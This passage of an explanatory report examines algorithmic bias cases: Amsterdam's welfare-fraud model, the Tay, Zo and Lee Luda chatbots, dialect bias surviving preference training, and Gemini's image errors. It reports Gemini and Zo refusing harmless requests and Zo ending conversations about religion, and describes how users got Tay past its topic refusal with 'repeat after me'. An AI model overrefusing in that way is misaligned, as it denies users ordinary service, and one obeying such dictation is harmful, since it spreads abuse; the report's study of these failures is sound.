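But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, which is the kind of conflict between fairness measures that the theorem predicts when base rates differ. The city had not tried to correct the bias against men. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

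Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that reweighting might help people with a migration background on average and still leave the model biased against a subgroup such as migrant women. As an evaluator checks more of these subgroups, each contains fewer people, which makes bias harder to detect.

### Welfare clients ask the city to stop

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. After its members objected, the city dropped some of the algorithm's inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It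 called the algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The argument about proportion is a good one. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it flags 24 people correctly and 97 wrongly. Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, so the true base rate was probably higher than 3%, but it was still far below the rate in the training data.

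Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. The council improved the design, but its main advice was not to use the algorithm.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July.

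Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was no better than they were at finding applications worth investigating. The bias also reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The comparison with caseworkers may be weaker than it sounds. The Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. But Lighthouse Reports' account of the method says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two directly. If so, the comparison relies on the caseworkers' earlier results with different applicants.

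De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to refine the model, but he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model selects cases better than staff do.

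### Why the correction did not last

Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the model did worse in live use. The increase in flags is the easiest part to explain. Suppose half of the training cases but only 7% of real applications merited investigation, and nothing else differed. A score of 0.56 means odds of about 1.27 to 1. Multiplying by 7/93 to allow for the lower base rate gives odds of about 0.1 to 1, so the model would have flagged people who had only about a 9% chance of needing investigation. A higher threshold would fix this, but not necessarily the bias.

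The people in the training data also differed from ordinary applicants, because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious, and the data contained no investigation results for the people they had let through. Reweighting removes the link between nationality and errors in the data it is applied to, but that link may be weaker among all applicants. If it is, the same weights overcorrect and cause more Dutch people to be wrongly flagged. The applicants may also have changed, since more than a year passed between the test applications and the pilot.

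Another problem is that the labels record the judgements of earlier staff. Sennay Ghebreab, who runs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model trained on such records inherits historical biases. If caseworkers were too quick to conclude that members of one group had made errors, reweighting by nationality only changes how much each judgement counts and does not reveal which ones were wrong.

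Part of the new bias may have been chance. If 800 women and 800 men had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 122 women and 100 men, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in nine. The evidence that Smart Check was biased against women is therefore not very strong, but a city that has to show its system is fair can't use that uncertainty as proof.

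Lighthouse Reports' analysis also has limits. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent the city their tests and received only totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

### Whether the pilot was a success

The pilot was arguably a success, because the city tested a risky system on a limited scale, found that it did not work and stopped before it could harm many people. De Koning had praised the city for setting out to "see if it was going to work". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, argues that any solution will take trial and error. He also asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

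De Zwart and the Participation Council think the city should never have attempted Smart Check. The city had used every recommended safeguard, but De Zwart still called the project "fundamentally a bad idea" because it judged people by past data about others. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, was not surprised by the result and said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory too. Amnesty also opposes using AI for such decisions. Bodaar, who had supported Smart Check, now says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

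The first view is partly right, because the pilot revealed faults that the tests on past data had missed. But the city could have found the same faults by running the reweighted model on new applications without acting on its flags, as it had done with the first version. Instead, the pilot put some applicants through needless investigations.

It is still an open question in the Netherlands whether governments should stop using such algorithms. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, finds it difficult to say, but thinks it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline in NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

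Stopping Smart Check did not make Amsterdam's welfare checks fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. In a 2024 draft letter, *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, the city says that a second person checks every decision on an application and that staff can take training on prejudice. The second check may catch a wrongful rejection, but it comes too late to spare someone a needless investigation.

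## Tay and Lee Luda, two chatbots withdrawn after hateful replies

Testing a system on past cases before it affects anyone, as Amsterdam could with Smart Check, is less useful for a chatbot that changes as strangers talk to it. Microsoft released one such chatbot, Tay, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, ran for 20 days on Facebook Messenger in the winter of 2020–21 before its operator suspended it over hateful replies about minorities. Both chatbots caused mainly representational harm, though Tay also insulted particular people, and Luda's developer had used private messages without proper consent.

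### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft gave Tay the persona of a 19-year-old girl and said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. The company had released similar chatbots in China and Japan without comparable trouble, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*.

Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets. Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that Tay denied the Holocaust, wrote that Hitler would have done a better job than the American president, and called the game developer Zoe Quinn a "whore". Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst posts, one of which called for genocide, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

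Users wrote many of these posts themselves and had Tay repeat them. A user could write "repeat after me", wait for Tay to agree, and then send a sentence for it to post word for word. BuzzFeed News describes a user who first tried to provoke an antisemitic remark. When Tay declined to comment on such issues, the user switched to "repeat after me". Tay therefore had some protection on sensitive subjects, but the repeat function bypassed it. Users could also send Tay photographs to caption, and some sent pictures of Hitler.

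Tay composed other offensive posts itself. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) describes an otherwise dull conversation in which a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". It called feminism a "cancer" but also wrote "i love feminism now". Without being asked to repeat them, it also made comments about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, that ranged from admiring to insulting.

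### What Tay learned from its users

It is still unclear how much Tay learned from the people who attacked it. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes its main database as a growing collection that took in users' conversations. One user's abuse could then influence Tay's reply to someone else. Microsoft's first statement also attributed the inappropriate responses to learning.

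The blogger Davi Ottenheimer disagreed, reporting in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that in almost all the objectionable ones Tay was repeating what users had dictated. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student, concluded that Microsoft had used ALICE, an open-source library of hand-written chatbot rules, or something similar, and had failed to remove its "repeat after me" rule. Such a rule needs no learning, because a programmer has already specified the response to a given phrase. On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Thomas also describes finding a discussion of Tay on the message board 4chan.

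Ottenheimer is probably right about most of the worst posts, but dictation does not explain the reply about Gervais. That reply doesn't prove that Tay learned from its attackers either. Microsoft had built Tay from public data, and public text contains many strange remarks about Hitler and opinions on both sides of feminism. A chatbot that drew on such text could contradict itself from its first hour.

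Better evidence of learning would be a change over time, such as Tay giving worse answers to the same harmless question in the evening than in the morning. Another sign would be replies that reused sentences other users had sent earlier. Microsoft's logs would presumably show whether Tay was learning, but when BuzzFeed News asked how Tay worked, the company said that was "part of the special sauce".

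### Whether Microsoft should have expected the attack

Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He said the company had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay, but he took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. Users of 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, did coordinate to some extent, encouraging each other to manipulate Tay.

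Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that software which learns from the public always has this vulnerability. Its developers can't know how it will behave after strangers have changed it, so they should expect bad surprises. The three had warned in 2008 that ignorance of a program's future behaviour does not excuse the people who release it. Ingram notes that Gawker Media had already got a Coca-Cola bot to tweet passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* in 2015. The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, in *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016), wrote that Microsoft should have known better, though she gave it credit for admitting the mistake.

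Microsoft's record in China and Japan is some defence, because it gave the company reason to think the idea could work. But it was weak evidence of how a chatbot would fare on Twitter, where people who enjoyed provoking it could do so in front of a large audience.

Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst, suggested simple precautions: a list of banned words, a narrower range of replies, or human moderation for the first few days. Miller and colleagues consider human monitoring in the first 24 hours the minimum. They argue that if staff had checked posts before publication, the public would have seen none of the abuse and the attackers would not have known whether they were succeeding.

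Human reviewers could have checked every post before it was published. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute on average, so if each check took five seconds, about nine people working at once could have kept up, although replies would have been slower. Removing the repeat function would have taken even less work and would have prevented many of the worst posts.

Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. A week after the launch, it accidentally put Tay back online during testing. The chatbot got stuck in a loop, repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers, according to Fortune (2016). Microsoft made the account private and never relaunched Tay.

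### Zo and the cost of avoiding words

In December 2016 Microsoft began testing Tay's successor, Zo, on the messaging app Kik (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot*). Microsoft later made Zo available on Facebook Messenger, Skype and other services. BuzzFeed News reported that Zo used the same underlying technology as Tay, though Microsoft called Zo's version more evolved. Microsoft programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion.

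A simple way to make a chatbot avoid a subject is a blacklist, a list of forbidden words and parts of words. If a draft reply contains one of these strings, the software can discard it. If a user's message contains one, the software can send a prepared answer that changes the subject. Schlesinger and colleagues describe a public blacklist for Twitter bots that blocks "Pakistan" and "homogenous" because both contain strings found in slurs. Its creator accepted blocking harmless words in order to miss less abuse.

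A blacklist is a crude classifier because it blocks every message that contains a listed word, including harmless ones. If the word names a religion or an ethnic group, many of those harmless messages will come from members of the group talking about their own lives.

Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes how this affected Zo's users. When the reporter wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied with sympathy and asked what had happened, but when she added "for being Muslim", it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Zo also dismissed a message about a bar mitzvah but chatted normally about going to church on Sunday. If a user persisted with a forbidden subject, Zo ended the conversation. The measure was apparently meant to prevent abuse of Muslims and Jews, but it gave them a worse service than Christians.

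Microsoft said it was using "checks and balances" to protect Zo from exploitation. After Quartz asked about the problem, Zo reacted less harshly to some words, including "Jews" and "Arabs", but still eventually left the conversation.

Zo offended people despite these restrictions. In its fourth message to a BuzzFeed News reporter, it called the Quran "very violent" in reply to a question about healthcare. A blacklist applied to users' messages can't prevent this, because the question contains nothing to block. Checking Zo's replies against a blacklist could have caught the word "Quran", so Microsoft either did not do this or had left the word off the list.

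Other offensive replies contain no word that a developer would want to ban. When Schlesinger and colleagues asked Zo what it thought of A Tribe Called Red, an Indigenous music group from Canada, it answered "Choctaw", the name of an unrelated Indigenous people. The researchers suggest that the software may have treated Indigenous names as interchangeable. Banning the name would prevent that reply but also stop Zo from talking about the Choctaw at all.

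Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that such replies were rare, that it had acted to eliminate them, and that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. If so, hostile users were not the cause this time. The company had trained Zo's personality on public conversations and some private chats, and the offensive remarks could have come from those. Microsoft shut Zo down in stages in 2019.

### Lee Luda and 100 million private messages

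Private chats were the main ingredient of Lee Luda, which the Seoul company Scatter Lab launched on 23 December 2020. Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and attracted more than 750,000 users within weeks. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises how the privacy regulator found that it worked:

1. Scatter Lab collected conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, through two other apps it ran. One of them, Science of Love, analysed couples' messages to estimate their affection for each other.
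2. It trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users.
3. It put 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a database of possible replies.
4. When someone wrote to Luda, the model selected one of these messages and sent it as the answer.

Luda sounded natural because each answer was something a real woman had once written to somebody else. But people say things in private that they would not say to a stranger. When asked about lesbians, Luda replied, "I hate them, they are creepy", according to The Korea Times (2021). It also described disabled people as "wrong" and called public transport seats reserved for pregnant women "disgusting".

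Scatter Lab already had a keyword filter, but it was not enough to catch the reply about lesbians, which contains no slur and would be an ordinary answer to a question about spiders. A filter has to check the question and the answer together to catch such a reply.

For the same reason, it is hard to say how that reply came about. The woman who first wrote it may have been talking about lesbians, in which case Luda repeated her prejudice. Or she may have been talking about something else, and the model may have learned from other conversations that disgust was a likely answer. Deleting prejudiced sentences from the reply database would fix the first problem but not the second.

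Scatter Lab at first defended Luda, saying it needed more training and would stabilise in time. On 11 January 2021, under growing criticism, the company apologised for Luda's discriminatory remarks and suspended the service. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) reports a dispute over who was to blame. Lee Jae-woong, a former chief executive of the car-sharing company Socar, held Scatter Lab responsible rather than the users who had exploited its chatbot. Namgung Hoon, the head of Kakao Games, thought Luda reflected young people's prejudices and worried that the government would overregulate a new industry.

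Users deserve less of the blame for Luda's hateful replies than for the sentences they dictated to Tay. Some users did manipulate Luda into sexual conversations, but asking a chatbot what it thinks of lesbians is not manipulation, and Scatter Lab had chosen both the data and the filter.

### A fine for the data

On 28 April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law. Users had agreed to terms that mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission ruled that this was not explicit consent, because users could not have guessed from that phrase that their messages would be used for a chatbot. The company had not deleted or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data. It had also posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub along with 1,431 messages that revealed 22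 first names and 34 locations.

The commission penalized Scatter Lab for its use of the data, not for the chatbot's hateful replies, so a company with proper consent could have built the same chatbot without breaking the rules at issue. The fine was small, at about 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages Scatter Lab had used. Users also brought a class action. A Seoul court ruled in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

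Scatter Lab promised to discard Luda's data and algorithms and start from scratch once the investigation ended, according to another article in The Korea Times (2021). It officially launched Luda 2.0 on its own platform on 27 October 2022, 21 months after the suspension. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* describes a generative model that wrote new sentences instead of sending old messages. According to the same article, the company had also trained it on new data without specific information on gender or age, and added a model to detect sexual content, aggression and bias in what users wrote.

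Removing age and gender from the data probably did little to reduce prejudice, because a hateful sentence is still hateful when nobody knows who wrote it. The detection model was more useful, since it could respond to a message's meaning and not just to listed words. Writing new sentences mainly addressed the privacy problem. In Daum's 2021 interview *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, Scatter Lab said it made that change because users were uncomfortable about their data.

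### Different causes, different remedies

Scatter Lab could have found Luda's prejudiced replies before launch by asking it about a few dozen minority groups. The same test might have found no problem with Tay if its later replies depended on what users taught it. Microsoft needed testers who would spend days trying to teach Tay hateful replies and then check how it answered other people.

One way to stop users from corrupting a chatbot is to have someone approve one person's messages before the chatbot uses them in conversations with others. Pandorabots, which hosts chatbots, does this. Its chief executive told Quartz that 4chan users had tried several times to corrupt its chatbot Mitsuku and failed. This approval screens only what a chatbot learns from its own conversations. It would not have helped with Luda, whose problem was in the original data, and it would not help with a chatbot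 that reads public posts while composing an answer, as Grok later did when it echoed posts on its platform.

Taking both chatbots offline stopped the hateful messages at once but did not fix either system, and screenshots of Tay's posts kept circulating. Restoring Tay to its launch version would have erased anything it had learned but left it open to the same attack. Scatter Lab had no earlier version of Luda built without the private messages.

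The successors lasted longer, but it is hard to tell which changes were responsible. Microsoft kept Zo off Twitter at first, restricted its subjects and, by its own account, introduced new abilities methodically. Scatter Lab changed its data, its model and its safeguards together. Because Zo's chats were private, few people saw any one bad reply, so a quieter public reaction does not prove that it offended fewer users. Scatter Lab counts about 2 million users and more than a billion conversations for Luda, but these figures do not measure safety. In 2024 the company launched Zeta, a platform where users act out stories with AI characters. The Asia Business Daily's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* has since criticised that service too.

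## Racial bias that remains after safety training

Keyword filters missed some of Lee Luda's hateful replies because the replies contained no hateful words. Developers of newer chatbots rely more on preference training, which rewards the model for answers that people rate highly. This training works well against openly racist statements, but researchers have found that trained models still judge people more harshly for writing in a Black American dialect. OpenAI, however, found that ChatGPT's replies very rarely reinforce a harmful stereotype when only the user's name changes.

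### One message in two dialects

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. For example, it uses "be" for habitual states, as in "I be so happy when I wake up". In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models are biased against people who write in this dialect. They adapted the matched-guise test, in which sociolinguists play listeners the same passage in two accents and ask about the speaker. Since the content is the same, any difference in the answers must come from the accent.

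The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. For each word, they averaged this score over all the pairs:

log(probability after the dialect version / probability after the standard version)

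If "lazy" had a probability of 0.4% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the other, the score would be log 2, or about 0.69. A positive score means the model links the word more strongly with the dialect. The method can detect a preference that users would rarely see, because a model seldom writes a word with a probability of 0.4%.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and compared the results with surveys in which Americans chose adjectives to describe Black people. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five words that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English, and among the top five in the 1933 and 1951 surveys. Overall, the models' associations were more negative than those in any of the surveys.

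The researchers then asked the models to make decisions about the writers. The models matched the dialect with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the text was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English.

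These rates do not predict real court decisions, because courts do not decide cases from a tweet. But the tweets were equally irrelevant as evidence in both dialects, so the models should have treated them the same way. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or mistakes could not adequately explain the results.

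### Better answers about race, the same judgements of dialect

Hofmann and colleagues call these associations covert racism, because they appear without any mention of race. To measure overt racism, they asked the models about Black people directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models with preference training, gave only positive words, such as "brilliant", while all their strongest associations with the dialect were negative.

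They also compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had no preference training. The scores below show how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about Black people (overt) | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging from dialect (covert) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that preference training worsens the gap between overt and covert racism. The gap widened because the overt answers improved while the covert ones stayed about the same. Only the overt change was statistically significant.

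GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of preference training. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment. They trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using three training methods and a public set of human preferences from Anthropic, and tested the models before and after. The covert associations kept the same overall pattern, while the overt ones shifted more. Neither training for three times as long nor translating the training examples into African American English solved the problem.

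They also found that Llama 3 linked the dialect with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. But almost every version linked the dialect with less prestigious jobs when the two sets of tweets differed in meaning.

### Why the training misses it

A model learns these associations from web text, which includes parodies of Black speech. Developers then filter out openly racist material, and raters reward polite statements about racial groups. But according to Hofmann and colleagues, the common preference datasets have no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. A model can therefore learn to answer questions about Black people politely without changing how it judges a message written in African American English.

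Preference training can also add bias. Many developers train a reward model, a program that imitates human raters and scores far more answers than people could. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American English, and frequently scored them below equivalent texts in mainstream English. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to treat the dialect itself as a flaw in an answer.

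Another explanation is that a model's safeguards work only when it detects that a question is about race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after its safety training. When asked whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to weapons, guilt or negative words, the model showed bias in 49.6% of cases before the training and 8.1% after. When it instead had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the biased share rose from 64.1% before the training to 91.4% after. Random pairing would give 50%.

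In a smaller Llama model, the researchers found that the trained version tended to process "black" in these word games as a colour. This makes the 91.4% hard to interpret as racism, since "black" has gloomy associations in English that have nothing to do with people. With names that clearly suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained 70B model's figure fell to 38.5%. When the researchers altered the smaller model's internal activity so that it processed "black" and "white" as races, its biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Recognising race seems to activate the safeguards, at least in part.

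If the same were true of dialect, telling a model which dialect it was reading should reduce the bias. The evidence is mixed. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found that labels reduced the gap for two of three models when the models rated each tweet separately, but widened it for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini when they compared two tweets. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) also found that naming the dialect increased bias. Perhaps preference training includes many questions about Black people but few about speakers of Bavarian, so the label activates the stereotype but not a safeguard.

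Safety training may still help in other ways. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compares an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with one whose safeguards were removed. Without the safeguards, the model gave users of African American English even simpler explanations, with readability scores 11% higher, while its accuracy fell by only 1%.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-4 was the newest model in the 2024 study, and developers have since replaced it several times. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, ran a similar test on 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He asked the models yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of texts instead of measuring the probabilities of words. The gaps below are the share of "yes" answers for African American English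 minus the share for standard English, averaged over the models.

| Question | Gap in "yes" answers (percentage points) | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The figure for professional tone is the least convincing evidence of prejudice, because a model's answer may only reflect most employers' view that the dialect is informal. The answers on intelligence and hiring are harder to defend. Törnberg wrote the dialect versions by adding features from a list, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that texts with more of these features produced stronger stereotypes. Natural writing might have fewer of them and therefore produce smaller gaps.

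Names gave a very different result. When Törnberg replaced a white name with a Black one in an otherwise identical short biography, all 19 models rated the person as more hireable, by 3 points on average. The advantage for Arab names was nearly 8 points. He suggests that developers overcorrected the form of bias that auditors check most often. But the same models rated people with Black names 6 points lower on self-discipline. An auditor who tested only the effect of names on hiring could conclude that the models favoured Black applicants, and miss the 31-point penalty for dialect.

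Other tests of names have also found small or inconsistent racial effects. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between first names to fill a gap in a sentence. The models preferred white names, but race mattered less than gender, age or the popularity of the name. In the pain study by Young and Matthews, changing the patient's name altered one model's decision on strong opioids in 18.9% of comparisons, but rerunning the identical case altered it in 16.0%.

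The size of the dialect gap also depends on whether a model rates texts separately or side by side. Kondapally and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate the 2,019 tweet pairs on 12 traits from 1 to 5. They divided the average difference in scores by its standard deviation, a measure of effect size in which 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models rated each tweet separately, the effect for how articulate it sounded was 0.59 to 0.69. When they rated the tweets in a pair side by side, the gaps grew for most traits, and DeepSeek's average effect rose by 52%. Software that ranks job applicants makes such comparisons, so a test that rates one text at a time could understate the harm.

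The researchers then trained Llama to give each dialect tweet the same scores it had given the standard version. This narrowed the gap for about half the traits, but the improvement was unreliable when the model compared the tweets directly. Asking the models to be fair also helped in many cases, though the result depended on the wording.

Newer models are not consistently less biased. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) ran a small test with 15 sentence pairs, in which a version of Claude Haiku had to choose between janitor and software engineer as each speaker's job. It chose janitor for 14 of the dialect speakers and 8 of the speakers of the standard language. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measures how strongly traits such as ethnicity and gender predict the education, job and social class of characters that a model invents.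 GPT-5 was among the most biased models and the older GPT-4o among the least.

These studies show that dialect bias was still present in models from all the major American developers in early 2026. They used different questions and texts, so they can't show whether the bias has grown or shrunk since 2024. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, who co-wrote the 2024 study, said in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* that developers seemed to have ignored the problem or been unaware of it.

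### Changing the user's name in ChatGPT

OpenAI used a different method to test its own product for bias. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the study, in which Eloundou and colleagues changed only the user's name and had a second language model compare the replies. ChatGPT may have a user's name because the user has provided it, and it can store the name for later conversations. Using a model to compare the replies protected privacy, because the researchers received totals without having to read private conversations. People checked the model's judgements by rating replies to messages from public collections instead.

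The researchers found no difference in the general quality of replies between groups. Harmful stereotypes were most common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story. OpenAI told reporters that less than 1% of name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is judging you based on your name*. That is a share of the cases where the name changed the reply, while the study's overall rate for gender stereotypes, under 0.1%, is a share of all pairs, so the two can't be compared directly.

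The study covered mainly English conversations, names common in the United States, two genders and four racial groups. In October 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than its earlier models, but Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that this referred to political bias. The figure does not measure how the model treats Black users.

### How both results can be right

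The dialect researchers made a model judge a stranger from one message. Most people ask ChatGPT for something else, such as a recipe or help with an email, and the model has no reason to say whether they seem lazy. A model can therefore strongly associate a dialect with traits such as laziness and almost never show it in ordinary replies.

OpenAI's method also could not have detected most dialect bias, because OpenAI gave ChatGPT the same message under two names. If ChatGPT gave a worse answer because the message was in African American English, it would do so under both names, and the comparison would show no difference. To find this bias, OpenAI would have to replay ordinary requests in two dialects and compare the replies.

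The dialect studies have the opposite weakness, because they don't show how often people ask a model for such a judgement. An employer who uses a model to rank applications asks for one every time, while a parent who uses it to plan meals may never do so. The low rate in the name study is good evidence about uses like meal planning but very weak evidence about uses like ranking applications.

Even in ordinary use, a low rate can mean many harmful replies. Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users who each start ten conversations, and that it knows the user's name in 15% of those conversations, roughly the share in OpenAI's study. If a harmful stereotype appeared in 0.1% of those 1.5 billion conversations, there would be 1.5 million such replies a week. Most, such as a story in which the nurse is always a woman, would do little damage individually. But few users would notice the bias, because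 each sees only the reply written for their own name.

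## Google's Gemini images and AI Overviews

Törnberg suspected that developers had overcorrected their models' bias about names. Google said it had overcorrected the image generator in its Gemini app, which in February 2024 drew people of colour as German soldiers of the Second World War and refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. In August 2026 another Google product showed a more familiar bias. When some users typed that they were alone with an African or an Indian, the AI-written answer above the search results advised them to leave or call the emergency services. The harm in both cases was mainly representational.

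### How the image generator drew the wrong people

Google's Gemini app began generating images of people at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, Gemini had drawn Black, Asian and Middle Eastern people as Nazi soldiers and Native Americans as Vikings, according to GZERO Media's *AI doesn’t understand race or history*. Thao Phan, in an essay for the Australian Academy of the Humanities, also mentions images of the American founding fathers and the Pope. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that users also complained that Gemini played down white people or left them out.

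A Google senior vice president explained the fault on the company's blog (Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). The first step below is general background, and the rest follows his account:

1. An image model learns from captioned pictures and tends to over-represent the people who appear in them most often. If 80% of its pictures of doctors show white men, a model that always draws the most typical doctor will show a white man nearly every time.
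2. Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that a user who asked for football players would not get players of only one ethnicity.
3. The tuning did not allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as one for German soldiers in 1943.
4. Over time the model also became more cautious than Google intended. It treated some harmless requests as sensitive and refused them.

In his account, Raghavan does not explain why the refusals affected white people in particular. He writes that Gemini should draw both "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog". The examples used to train the model to be cautious may have included hostile requests for all-white images, but this is a guess.

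Many outsiders inferred that the app rewrote users' requests. Gemini was a chatbot that passed requests to a separate image model, Imagen 2, and software between the two could have added words such as "diverse" or the name of an ethnic group. A request for "a German soldier in 1943" would then reach Imagen 2 as a request for a Black or Asian German soldier. Raghavan mentions only "tuning", which could mean rewriting requests or training the model further. He also says that Google did the tuning when it built the feature in Gemini, and that the app is separate from the company's underlying models. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. If the theory is right, Google could have corrected the images of soldiers without retraining the image model.

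### The pause on images of people

Google first promised to fix what it called "inaccuracies in some historical" depictions, according to AllSides' *Google Chatbot’s A.I. Images Put People of Color in Nazi-Era Uniforms* (2024). On Thursday 22 February, it stopped Gemini from making any images of people. Raghavan's apology followed the next day, after two shorter statements that week (9to5Google's *Google explains how it got Gemini image generation ‘wrong’*).

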